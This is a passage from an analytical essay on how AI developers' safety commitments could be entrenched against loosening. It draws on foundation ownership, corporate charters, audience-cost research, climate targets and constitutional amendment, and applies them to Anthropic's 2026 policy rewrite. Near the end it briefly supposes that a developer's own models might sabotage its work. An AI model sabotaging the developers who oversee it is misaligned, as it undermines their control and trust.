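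OpenAI can't rewrite these conditions alone, because the attorneys general are parties to them. This is an advantage over a company policy, since an outsider with legal power must agree to any change. Both officials are elected, though, and their successors might have other priorities. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure hurt its valuation in a share sale, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The public can protest such a change but can't vote on it.

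### Companies that foundations own

A few old industrial companies have used similar devices for much longer. Advocates call the general idea steward-ownership, in which people committed to a company's purpose hold the votes but can't sell them or take most of the profits for themselves.

The simplest version uses a veto share. Managers keep nearly all the votes, while an outside foundation holds about 1% and can block any sale of the company or change to its ownership rules. The German search engine Ecosia adopted this structure in 2018. The foundation has no role in running the business, so it only occasionally has to decide a narrow question. The holder of a veto over changes to an AI developer's framework could have a similarly limited job.

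Other companies put most of the votes in a foundation or a trust. At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a separate trust of current and former managers and outsiders has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. At the drug maker Novo Nordisk, a Danish foundation holds a little over a quarter of the capital and about three quarters of the votes. In September 2022, the family of Patagonia's founder gave all of the outdoor clothing company's voting shares, 2% of the total, to a trust and the other 98% of shares to an environmental nonprofit.

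Research on Danish companies led by the economist Steen Thomsen found that those owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. By one widely quoted estimate, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. The companies that founders give to foundations are usually already successful, so some of the difference probably comes from which companies are chosen. Patagonia's arrangement is too recent to provide much evidence.

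Foundation ownership can also help a company survive without making it keep its promises. Bosch had been under foundation ownership for decades when it paid a €90 million fine in 2019 for its part in the diesel scandal. It had supplied engine controls with software that helped carmakers cheat emissions tests. The ownership rules prevented a takeover of Bosch but did not cover emissions software.

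A foundation that controls a company's votes can also push it to move faster, and can replace cautious directors as well as reckless ones. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster and deeper changes as the company lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair.

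The rules binding a foundation can change too. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's shares. In 2007, when the company wanted room to finance acquisitions, the foundation changed the requirement to a majority of the votes and a quarter of the capital. Danish foundations need a public authority's approval for such changes, which is a stronger check than most AI developers face, but the authority approved this one.

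### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. Unilever couldn't easily remove the directors, who chose their own successors. For about twenty years, any disagreements mostly stayed private.

In July 2021 the independent board said that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and Gioino reports that the company's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. That figure probably overstates the boycott's effect, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the week of the announcement and made an unpopular bid for another company's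 consumer health business the next January.

In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, so the ice cream stayed on sale everywhere the directors had wanted it withdrawn. The independent board sued, failed to get a court order blocking the sale, and settled that December. The conflict continued over other political statements. In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive for supporting its activism, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025.

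Fried and co-author Idan Reiter use the case to argue that people appointed to guard a mission can harm investors and also defeat the mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats after the board dismissed Altman. The comparison covers only three companies, including Anthropic, so it supports little more than a warning.

Ben & Jerry's directors lost because they had authority over the brand's mission, but Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it. A trust with a veto over a developer's framework could fail the same way if the developer transferred a model to an affiliate with no framework. The directors' mandate was also so broad that Unilever could hardly have predicted in 2000 which political dispute would cost it money. Investors could at least price in a veto limited to published red lines, because they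 would know beforehand what the trustees could block.

### Putting the framework in the charter

All these devices protect a purpose, or the right to choose the people who interpret it. A purpose can't replace a threshold, because directors could sincerely use "the long-term benefit of humanity" to justify either keeping a red line or dropping it. Anthropic defended its February 2026 rewrite partly on the ground that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

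Charters can be more specific than this. According to loops, Anthropic's charter already requires the company to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, so a charter can refer to a model's abilities. Delaware law also lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the charter, as long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. The red lines could therefore stay in the framework, where staff can update them, and the charter would control only how they are loosened.

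For a company with a trust like Anthropic's, the provision might have these parts:

1. **The framework.** The company must maintain a published safety framework. The version on file with the trust on a stated date is the baseline.
2. **Loosening.** No change that loosens a commitment takes effect until the trust has consented in writing and 90 days have passed since publication. If the direction is unclear, the change counts as a loosening.
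3. **Tightening.** The board can tighten a commitment at once by an ordinary vote.
4. **Transfers.** The same rules apply to any affiliate that trains, holds or uses the company's models.
5. **Self-protection.** Nobody can amend this provision, whether directly or through a merger or a move to another state, without the trust's consent. No power to overrule the trust applies to it.

The main advantage of a charter provision requiring the trust's consent over a clause in the framework is legal force. Delaware courts generally treat an act that violates the charter as void, so if the board published a looser threshold without the trust's consent, the old threshold would remain the company's policy. As a shareholder, the trust could ask a court to confirm this. It wouldn't need to prove a loss, the requirement that makes a red line hard to enforce by contract.

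The provision deliberately doesn't require the company to comply with every word of the framework. If it did, a test finished three days late would breach the charter, and lawyers would respond by making the framework vague. But executives would still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The charter could let the trust order an outside finding when it disagrees, but the trustees would then have to judge technical disputes.

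Self-protection is the hardest part to get right. Without the last sentence, the founders and employees could use their apparent power over the trust to remove the requirement for its consent. But that sentence could also let a captured or careless trust block a sensible correction for years. An independent court-appointed trustee with the power to break a long deadlock might reduce that danger.

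Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, a majority of directors and four founders could adopt such a provision, because the board could propose the amendment and the founders' 50.1% would carry the shareholder vote. After that, the same people couldn't loosen a red line without the trust's consent.

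## Public promises and the cost of breaking them

A company needs votes from its directors and shareholders to put a red line in its charter, but it can make a public promise in a blog post. Outsiders normally can't enforce that promise, so the company's main reason to keep it is the reaction it expects if it doesn't. Political scientists, who have studied the same problem in presidents and prime ministers, use the term "audience cost" for the penalty a leader faces from those watching after backing down from a public promise.

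### How an audience makes a promise credible

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which popularized the idea of audience costs, models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and its threats are easier to believe because its opponent knows this.

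The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model without a certain safeguard, and releasing it early would gain the company *G*. Breaking the promise would lose it staff, customers and trust, a total loss of *A*. If *A* is greater than *G*, the company will keep its promise, and anyone who knows both figures can rely on it.

For *A* to be large, people have to notice the broken promise, care about it, and have some way to punish the company. If *n* is the chance that they notice and *D* is the damage they then do, *A* = *n* × *D*. To deter a company that would gain $300 million from an early release, *D* must reach $300 million if people are certain to notice, or $3 billion if the chance is one in ten. Research on states is consistent with this. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimated audience costs from international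 dispute records and found that they depend on whether a country has a free press and on its rules for removing the leader.

Some companies may make a promise that they already expect to break. Such a company would release the model whether or not it had promised anything, so *G* doesn't affect whether it promises. It promises whenever the reward for promising, *r*, exceeds the penalty for being caught, *A*. Outsiders can therefore infer something about a company's intentions from a public promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the reward for making it.

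A company can also gain repeatedly from dropping a promise, while people may punish it only once. If a red line would delay three launches at a cost of $300 million each, an audience cost of $500 million would deter the company from breaking it for one launch, but not from dropping it permanently, which would save $900 million.

### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to avoid this problem. He asked Americans to judge how a president handled one foreign country's invasion of another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. Neither president used force, so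 any difference in approval can be attributed to the empty threat.

Tomz also randomly varied the details, including the invader's type of government, motive and military power. He found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger the further the president had escalated before backing down. Among the respondents who disapproved, 72% gave the president's inconsistency as the reason. The share falls to 61% when excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation.

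A developer's red line is usually a promise not to do something, whereas a president's threat of force is a promise to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both kinds of promise on about 2,200 people, divided into six groups. Some read about a president who threatened force and then backed out, and others about a president who promised to stay out of the conflict and then joined it. The president lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out.

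In two of the groups, the president also said that new information had prompted the change. This reduced the penalty for joining the conflict, and reduced the penalty for backing out even more, to the point that respondents rewarded the president for it. The claim alone was enough, since respondents had no way to check it. A developer that loosens a red line because its "understanding has improved" can hope for similar leniency, whether or not the claim is true.

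The experiments probably overstate the backlash a company would face. The survey told every respondent about the broken promise, and they could express disapproval without giving anything up, whereas a customer who wants to punish an AI developer has to change suppliers. But respondents also worried about whether people would believe later American promises, and that concern applies to a company that intends to keep making promises.

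### Doubts from real crises

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats that left them no way out, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. In these crises, no public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

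If that holds for AI, a developer that drops a promise to pause will anger people who wanted it to pause anyway, while people who wanted the next model will mostly not mind. The developer's paying customers are more likely to be in the second group.

Snyder and Borghard also describe how leaders avoid carrying out their threats. Leaders may say that the opponent's action isn't the kind the threat covered, that a small step already fulfilled it, or that they will act later. Vaguer threats make this easier. A developer can similarly say that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, or that a different safeguard works as well.

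The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. According to Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist who disputes them, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their own hands, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes of crises better. Slantchev replied that part of this criticism targets the claim that democracies are especially able to create audience costs, which he says the theory doesn't make. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some doubts about the theory but don't think tracing decisions through the historical record can settle the matter. One reason is the selection problem. If a leader avoids making a threat for fear of the consequences of backing down, the audience cost has worked, but historians have no broken threat to find.

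### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets are a closer comparison. They are voluntary and public, and the company can rewrite them. Many also had end dates, so researchers could check what happened. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, in *Nature Climate Change*) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. It counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

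| Outcome | Companies | Press releases about the outcome | Companies with media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed the target | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

A target counts as having disappeared if the company set it but never disclosed the result. Finnair's 2020 target is an example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 came, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned the target. Finnair had new ones for 2025 and 2045.

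Some of these companies may have replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But of the vanished targets that Jiang and colleagues could check against a company's own emissions data, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, since only 15% disappeared in 2020.

Companies that missed their targets suffered no measurable penalty on average. Their share prices didn't react significantly when the results came out, and media sentiment and the number of environmental shareholder proposals didn't change significantly either. Their environmental ratings didn't fall, except for one agency's scores for companies that had missed easy targets. Yet the companies' ratings and media sentiment had improved when they first announced the targets. In the terms used above, *r* was positive and *A* was close to zero, so even a company with no intention of cutting emissions had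 a reason to promise cuts.

The press reported the failures of only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three had admitted missing the target in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares did 4.2% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's did 5.8% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but Jiang and colleagues worry that candid companies may suffer more than those that hide their failures. Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose reports they found, only 26 had acknowledged the miss.

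If AI developers had the same chance of press coverage as those 88 companies, about 3%, the damage would have to reach $8.8 billion to deter a company that would gain $300 million from breaking a promise. Journalists follow the leading AI developers much more closely than they follow most companies' emissions, so the damage needed is probably far lower for a headline promise, though it may not be much lower for one in a footnote. Anthropic narrowed its insider-theft standard in May 2025 by changing a footnote, and that kind of loosening is easy to miss.

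The study also found that more targets disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure. One possible explanation is that companies under more scrutiny lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. The state AI laws could create the same incentive, because they fine a developer for breaking its framework but not for amending it. Fewer targets disappeared in countries with a freer press, which again suggests that it matters whether people notice a dropped target.

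### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The change got wide press coverage, and human rights groups and some staff objected. About 300 of Google DeepMind's employees in London reportedly tried to join a union that spring, partly because of the change, but Google didn't restore the pledge.

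Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7% the next day, but the disappointing cloud revenue and much larger spending plan it had reported the evening before explain the fall better than the dropped pledge does. The staff reaction is more informative. Employees had enough influence to help bring about the pledge in 2018 but not to save it in 2025. The promise was clear and famous, and its audience cared about it, but competition had given Google more reason to drop it and the staff had less power.

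### How people reacted to Anthropic's rewrite

The best test so far for AI red lines came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with duties that depend on what its rivals do. Semafor reported that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development", and quoted an executive's explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that most mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises, and cites the Wall Street Journal's headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments".

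His main complaint is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made trust and coordination harder between developers and with governments. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold a company accountable when it breaks its promises.

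Other critics said people had relied on the promise. One said many had made career decisions because of it, and another said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy really did bind the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Some outsiders had warned well before 2026 that Anthropic would probably never pause, so the company would have lost little trust with them by revising the policy.

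There is much less evidence that anyone acted on their disapproval. Nobody seems to have publicly resigned over the rewrite, and no large customer is known to have left because of it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, had resigned about two weeks before the rewrite with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, but the letter didn't mention the policy. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in mid-February and more than $30 billion in early April.

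So the audience cost was too small to show up in Anthropic's sales and presumably much smaller than the cost of a long pause. It may still have been substantial, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the rewrite. The timing makes its size especially hard to judge. In the same week, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and many people who heard about Anthropic that week heard that it had kept a promise.

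Anthropic also chose when and how to change its policy, and it had probably concluded that it could withstand the reaction. The case is therefore weak evidence about developers that kept a red line because they feared a worse reaction. Some of the damage may come later, if fewer people believe the next promise. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic no longer had any commitments, "only statements of intent". Part of that damage falls on other developers, since one that sincerely offers a red line in 2027 will also find it harder to persuade people, and Anthropic has no reason to take that into account.

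### Who could make a developer pay

| Audience | How it might find out | What it can do | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Often before the public | Protest, leave or talk to the press | They own shares, and many may agree with the change |
| Business customers | Press coverage | Move to another supplier | The other supplier's red lines may be weaker |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Published frameworks and reports | Pursue misleading statements or pass stricter laws | Loosening a policy openly is rarely illegal |
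| Rival developers | They read each other's frameworks closely | Drop their own matching commitments | A looser rival may be convenient for them |

Staff are probably the strongest audience, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, but they used it to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Whether staff protect a red line depends on what they want, which fits Snyder and Borghard's finding about the public.

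Customers can also punish a developer for keeping its limits, as the US Department of Defense did to Anthropic. That punishment was much more visible than any consequence of the February rewrite.

If several developers keep similar red lines partly because the others do, each has a reason to hesitate before being the first to loosen its own. But rivals punish a loosening by loosening their own frameworks, and much of the harm falls on the public. Competitor clauses make this kind of retaliation easier.

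### Wording that raises or lowers the cost

A developer can set much of its future audience cost when it drafts the promise. Compare two versions of a red line:

- "We aim to apply appropriate safeguards as our understanding of the risks develops."
- "We will not release a model that scores above 60 on this test until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the safeguards work."

It would be hard to catch a developer breaking the first promise. A journalist could check the second and sum up a breach in a headline. Repeating a promise probably also makes breaking it more damaging, much as escalation does in Tomz's experiments, so a company whose leaders and recruiters have praised a red line for years has more to lose than one that mentioned it once in an appendix.

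Calling a framework a "living document", as OpenAI does, makes revising it less damaging to the developer because readers have been warned that the text will change. But the phrase doesn't specify how much can change. Karnofsky saw Anthropic's February rewrite as the kind of overhaul to expect in a new type of policy. Critics answered that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause. Mowshowitz also thought it was misleading to call the change a natural extension of a living document. A developer could avoid that argument by saying which parts it expects to update and which it doesn't.

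Similarly, he writes that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. The old policy had a competitor clause, but he thought it read like an exception for emergencies. An openly conditional promise is easier to abandon when the condition fails, but it is also less useful to anyone planning around it.

The experiments on new information suggest that a developer could also usefully state in advance what evidence would justify loosening a red line, such as a named trial showing that the model gives novices no significant help. It could then still claim the leniency people show to those who change position because of new information, but only by producing the evidence. If it loosened the red line because a rival had moved ahead, anyone could see that it had not met its own condition.

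Stronger wording also has a drawback, because a company that expects serious consequences for breaking a promise may not make it. Snyder and Borghard found leaders avoiding firm commitments in the same way, by keeping their threats vague to preserve room for manoeuvre. Developers that watched the reaction to Anthropic's rewrite may draw the same lesson and publish frameworks that nobody could accuse them of breaking.

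## When a harder rule protects, and how it is got round

All the devices described so far work only if a rule that is harder to change on paper also changes less in practice. National constitutions are the best place to check this, because there are hundreds of them and both their amendment rules and their amendments are public.

### What constitutions show

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the results against 32 national constitutions. He attributed differences in amendment rates mainly to a constitution's length and how hard it is to amend, and an equation combining the two came close to predicting the actual rates. Long constitutions presumably need more amendments because they contain more details that can go out of date. Safety frameworks are probably similar, so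 a developer that names exact tests and scores should expect to revise its framework more often than one that promises "appropriate safeguards".

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that half of all national constitutions last no more than about 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, probably because politicians who can't amend a document have more reason to replace it. However, the measure of flexibility combined the written procedure with how often each country had amended its constitution, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Contiades and Fotiadou also warn in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that a constitution that lasts isn't necessarily a good one. A safety framework could likewise survive for decades because its owner kept weakening it.

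Two of the same researchers later came to doubt that the rules mattered much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) argued that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicts change better than its formal rule. Nobody has surveyed these attitudes worldwide, so they estimated them from the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, no feature of the formal rules had a statistically significant effect, and higher voting thresholds were even associated with more amendments.

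The amendment rate of a country's previous constitution is a crude measure of its amendment culture. The United States had one earlier constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and never amended it. By this measure, *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, American amendment culture is "fossilized", although the Articles were in force for only about eight years. Countries on their first constitution automatically score zero. Using up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2020) found that the previous amendment rate was no longer a reliable predictor after controlling for survey measures of national culture. More individualistic countries amended more often, so culture may still matter even if past amendments are a poor way to measure it.

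Tsebelis (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Changing the Rules*, defends the older view that amendment rules matter. Most of the democracies he checked kept equally difficult amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a country that amended its old and new constitutions at a similar rate may have been responding to the same rule rather than to a lasting culture. Using his own measure of difficulty on 103 democracies, he found that countries with hard rules amended rarely, while some countries with easy rules amended often and others hardly ever. This pattern was clearer for amendments that experts rated as important, though some countries had only one expert rater.

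If Tsebelis is right, a hard amendment rule limits change, while an easy one leaves it to whoever is in power. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to entrench red lines, but the effect is probably weaker for companies than for countries. A government that ignores an amendment rule usually faces courts, an opposition and voters, whereas a company that ignores its own framework may face nobody with the power to stop it.

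The same procedure can also work differently in different places. Greece requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment, which should let voters judge the proposal. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, Greeks mostly vote on the parties' general programmes, so the election lengthens the process without giving voters much say over the amendment. A developer that required a shareholder meeting between two board votes might similarly add delay but little scrutiny.

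Habits can make change difficult even where the rules make it easy. Britain has no entrenched constitutional document, yet its politicians show some restraint about changing the constitution. Anthropic may once have shown similar restraint. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2025, and it took a year, although adopting it required only an ordinary board vote. But Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in nineteen weeks, so such habits can fade quickly.

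### Five ways round

People who can't change a rule can sometimes get the same result another way, most commonly by reinterpreting it. In 1972 the US Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment to the states, and too few ratified it in time. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court interpreted the existing constitution as prohibiting much of the sex discrimination the amendment was aimed at. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* observes that it became harder to argue that the amendment would make a significant legal difference. At an AI developer, the person who decides what "substantially" means in a threshold has similar power, and can use it for good or bad changes.

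A body can also leave a rule in place and not enforce it. The EU's treaties set a reference limit of 3% of national income for government deficits, and changing it takes the agreement of every member state. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedures against them. The Court of Justice annulled that decision the next year, but neither country ever paid a fine.

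Sometimes people get round a hard amendment rule by writing a new document. Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all thirteen American states, and every attempt had failed for lack of it. In 1787 a convention called to revise the Articles drafted a new constitution instead, and provided that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

A developer can move a promise to a companion text with weaker rules. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the "affirmative case" it had promised at its AI research threshold with Roadmap goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

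The last way is to replace the people whose approval is needed. South Africa's constitution protected the right of "Coloured" citizens, the official term for people of mixed descent, to vote on the same roll as white citizens in the Cape. Removing that right required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament sitting together. The government didn't have two thirds, but it could change how senators were chosen with an ordinary majority. In 1955 it enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled the new seats with supporters, and the next year it took the Coloured voters off the roll. A company that gives a trust a veto over its red lines needs to protect the rules for appointing trustees as carefully as the veto itself.

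### When a harder rule is worth having

A harder rule helps when it blocks bad loosenings and does harm when it blocks good ones. Let *b* be the share of proposed loosenings that are bad, meaning that they add more danger than they are worth. Suppose the rule blocks a share *Qb* of the bad ones and *Qg* of the good ones. Blocking a bad loosening saves *L* on average, blocking a good one wastes *G*, and running the rule costs *c* per proposal. The rule is worth having if:

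*b* × *Qb* × *L* > (1 − *b*) × *Qg* × *G* + *c*

The table uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers. It assumes that 40% of proposed loosenings are bad, that *L* is 10, *G* is 4 and *c* is 0.5. The last column assumes that 60% of the blocked bad changes happen anyway through one of the five routes above.

| What the rule blocks | Gain from blocking bad changes | Loss from blocking good changes | Running cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if 60% of blocked bad changes return |
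|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of bad, 50% of good | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 70% of bad, 20% of good | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.8 | +0.1 |

The first rule makes all changes harder, whatever their merit. It is barely worth having, and not at all once more than 15% of the bad changes it blocks get made another way. The second rule distinguishes between good and bad changes, and remains worthwhile until that share reaches about 65%. A developer therefore gains more from a rule that tests the reasons for a change, such as one requiring evidence or the consent of someone with no stake in a launch, than from one that only requires more votes.

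The last column slightly understates the net benefit of harder rules, because good changes that are blocked can also be made by another route. If 60% of them are, the net benefits are −0.2 and +0.4.

The result depends heavily on *L*. If the loss from a bad loosening is 100 instead of 10, the clumsy rule is worth having even after 60% of the changes it blocks return. So people who think that dropping a red line could contribute to a catastrophe will tend to favour rigid rules. They may also underestimate *G*, because a bad rule that a company can't drop may divert its staff from more useful safety work. This possibility was central to the argument over Anthropic's rewrite.

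### Should Anthropic's promises have been rigid?

Karnofsky has written that safety frameworks were meant to get companies to build safeguards faster, let regulators later adopt practices that had worked, and increase agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard. In effect, he wants a high *Qb* and a low *Qg*.

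His main evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Making its models resistant to jailbreaks required help from many teams that had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. He believes the RSP got them to cooperate and that the models would be less resistant without it. He was much less happy with the promises about future models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would cross thresholds that people took to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

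Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed these thresholds, although he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions. His solution was to set targets that are ambitious but achievable, since a runner who aims for a personal best will usually do better than one who aims for a world record.

The jailbreak example doesn't clearly support looser promises, though, because the old policy's threat of delay still applied while the teams were doing that work. Karnofsky thinks the motivation came mostly from a public goal that the leadership supported. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models, but still considers them strong. They may be enough for a six-month goal, but they seem less likely to be enough for a safeguard that would cost hundreds of millions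 of dollars, since few executives would spend that much to avoid embarrassment.

GovAI's researchers compared Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could also have kept the promise and used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. The researchers preferred that it drop the promise openly and add other measures, partly because they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

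GovAI also noted that the default had changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI argued that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would put Anthropic far behind a careless rival.

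Critics thought the change went further than Anthropic suggested. Mowshowitz quotes the old competitor clause, which assumed that Anthropic's models would add little risk once a rival had gone ahead. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold, even if that adds a lot of risk. He also argues that Anthropic's account of the old policy's successes supports making promises hard to break, because the company achieved them while treating its promises that way.

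Other critics focused on rival developers. One objected to the idea that careful developers must keep up with careless ones, because a developer that moves as fast as it can is no longer being careful. Another compared Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry to preaching veganism while eating meat.

Karnofsky replied that a pause would do little good at the moment, because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity and might find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look alarmist. He didn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubted that anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

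If a rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever Anthropic does, 70% of the harm from a bad loosening might happen anyway. In that case, *L* in the test falls from 10 to 3, and even the more discriminating rule has a net benefit of −0.1. Rivals who don't stop therefore weaken the case for a rigid promise to pause, although the calculation leaves out any value the promise has in persuading other developers or governments to act. Karnofsky observes that governments are much more willing to require practices that companies already follow, but he thinks promises that companies don't intend to keep mislead governments.

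The argument about rivals applies to only some of the commitments that the rewrite changed. Even if a competitor is reckless, a list of abilities that may need stronger safeguards is just as useful to Anthropic, and the company's own models are no less likely to sabotage its work. Anthropic could reasonably have attached conditions to its promise to pause while making the other commitments hard to loosen.

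### What each device would have done in February 2026

Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement who approved the rewrite or how much notice they were given. The table is therefore an inference from the published changes and Karnofsky's account, on the assumption that each device was already in force for the old policy.

| Device | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of changes | Exposed it | Readers would have seen the 27 material changes that Anthropic's account left out |
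| 90 days' notice | Delayed it to 25 May | A case prepared over a year would probably have survived three more months |
| Advisory outside review | Exposed it | GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but ended up mostly approving |
| Supermajority of directors | Probably neither blocked nor delayed it | Its supporters had a year to persuade the board |
| Trust's right of consent | Could have blocked it | Nobody outside knows what the trustees thought |
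| One-way rule | Delayed only the loosenings | Risk Reports could have started at once |
| Expiry date on the loosenings | Exposed them again at renewal | The board would have had to defend them with newer evidence |
| Contract with outsiders | Could have blocked the loosening of any promise it contained | The developer would have needed the holders' agreement |
| Charter provision | Could have blocked it | The trust could have gone to court if the board ignored its refusal |
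| Public promise | Exposed it | Anthropic kept the change despite the criticism |

Most of the devices would have slowed or publicised the rewrite without stopping it, but they could still have been useful. Some of the 27 unannounced changes had little to do with rivals or with the difficulty of future safeguards, and Anthropic might have dropped them if it had been forced to list them beforehand.

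The one-way rule would also have caused a problem that Karnofsky describes. He thinks the Roadmap is incompatible with the old promises, because staff need to know whether to work on achievable goals or on whatever would make the risk very low. With a 90-day wait for the loosenings, Anthropic would have had both plans in force until late May. Three months of confusion seems tolerable for a change of this size, but a trust that kept refusing could have made it last for years.

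With a right of consent, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust might have negotiated instead of refusing outright. They could have accepted conditional promises about pausing but insisted on keeping the security audits in the RSP. They could also have asked in February for the power over outside reviews that Anthropic gave them in April.

If the trustees had refused, Anthropic could still have got round the old policy without amending it, by defining the safeguards for its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected that option, but another company, or Anthropic under more pressure, might not. Anthropic could also have waited until a rival crossed a threshold and then used the competitor clause. To prevent both, the trustees would have needed a right of consent over new definitions and any use of that clause, as well as over amendments.
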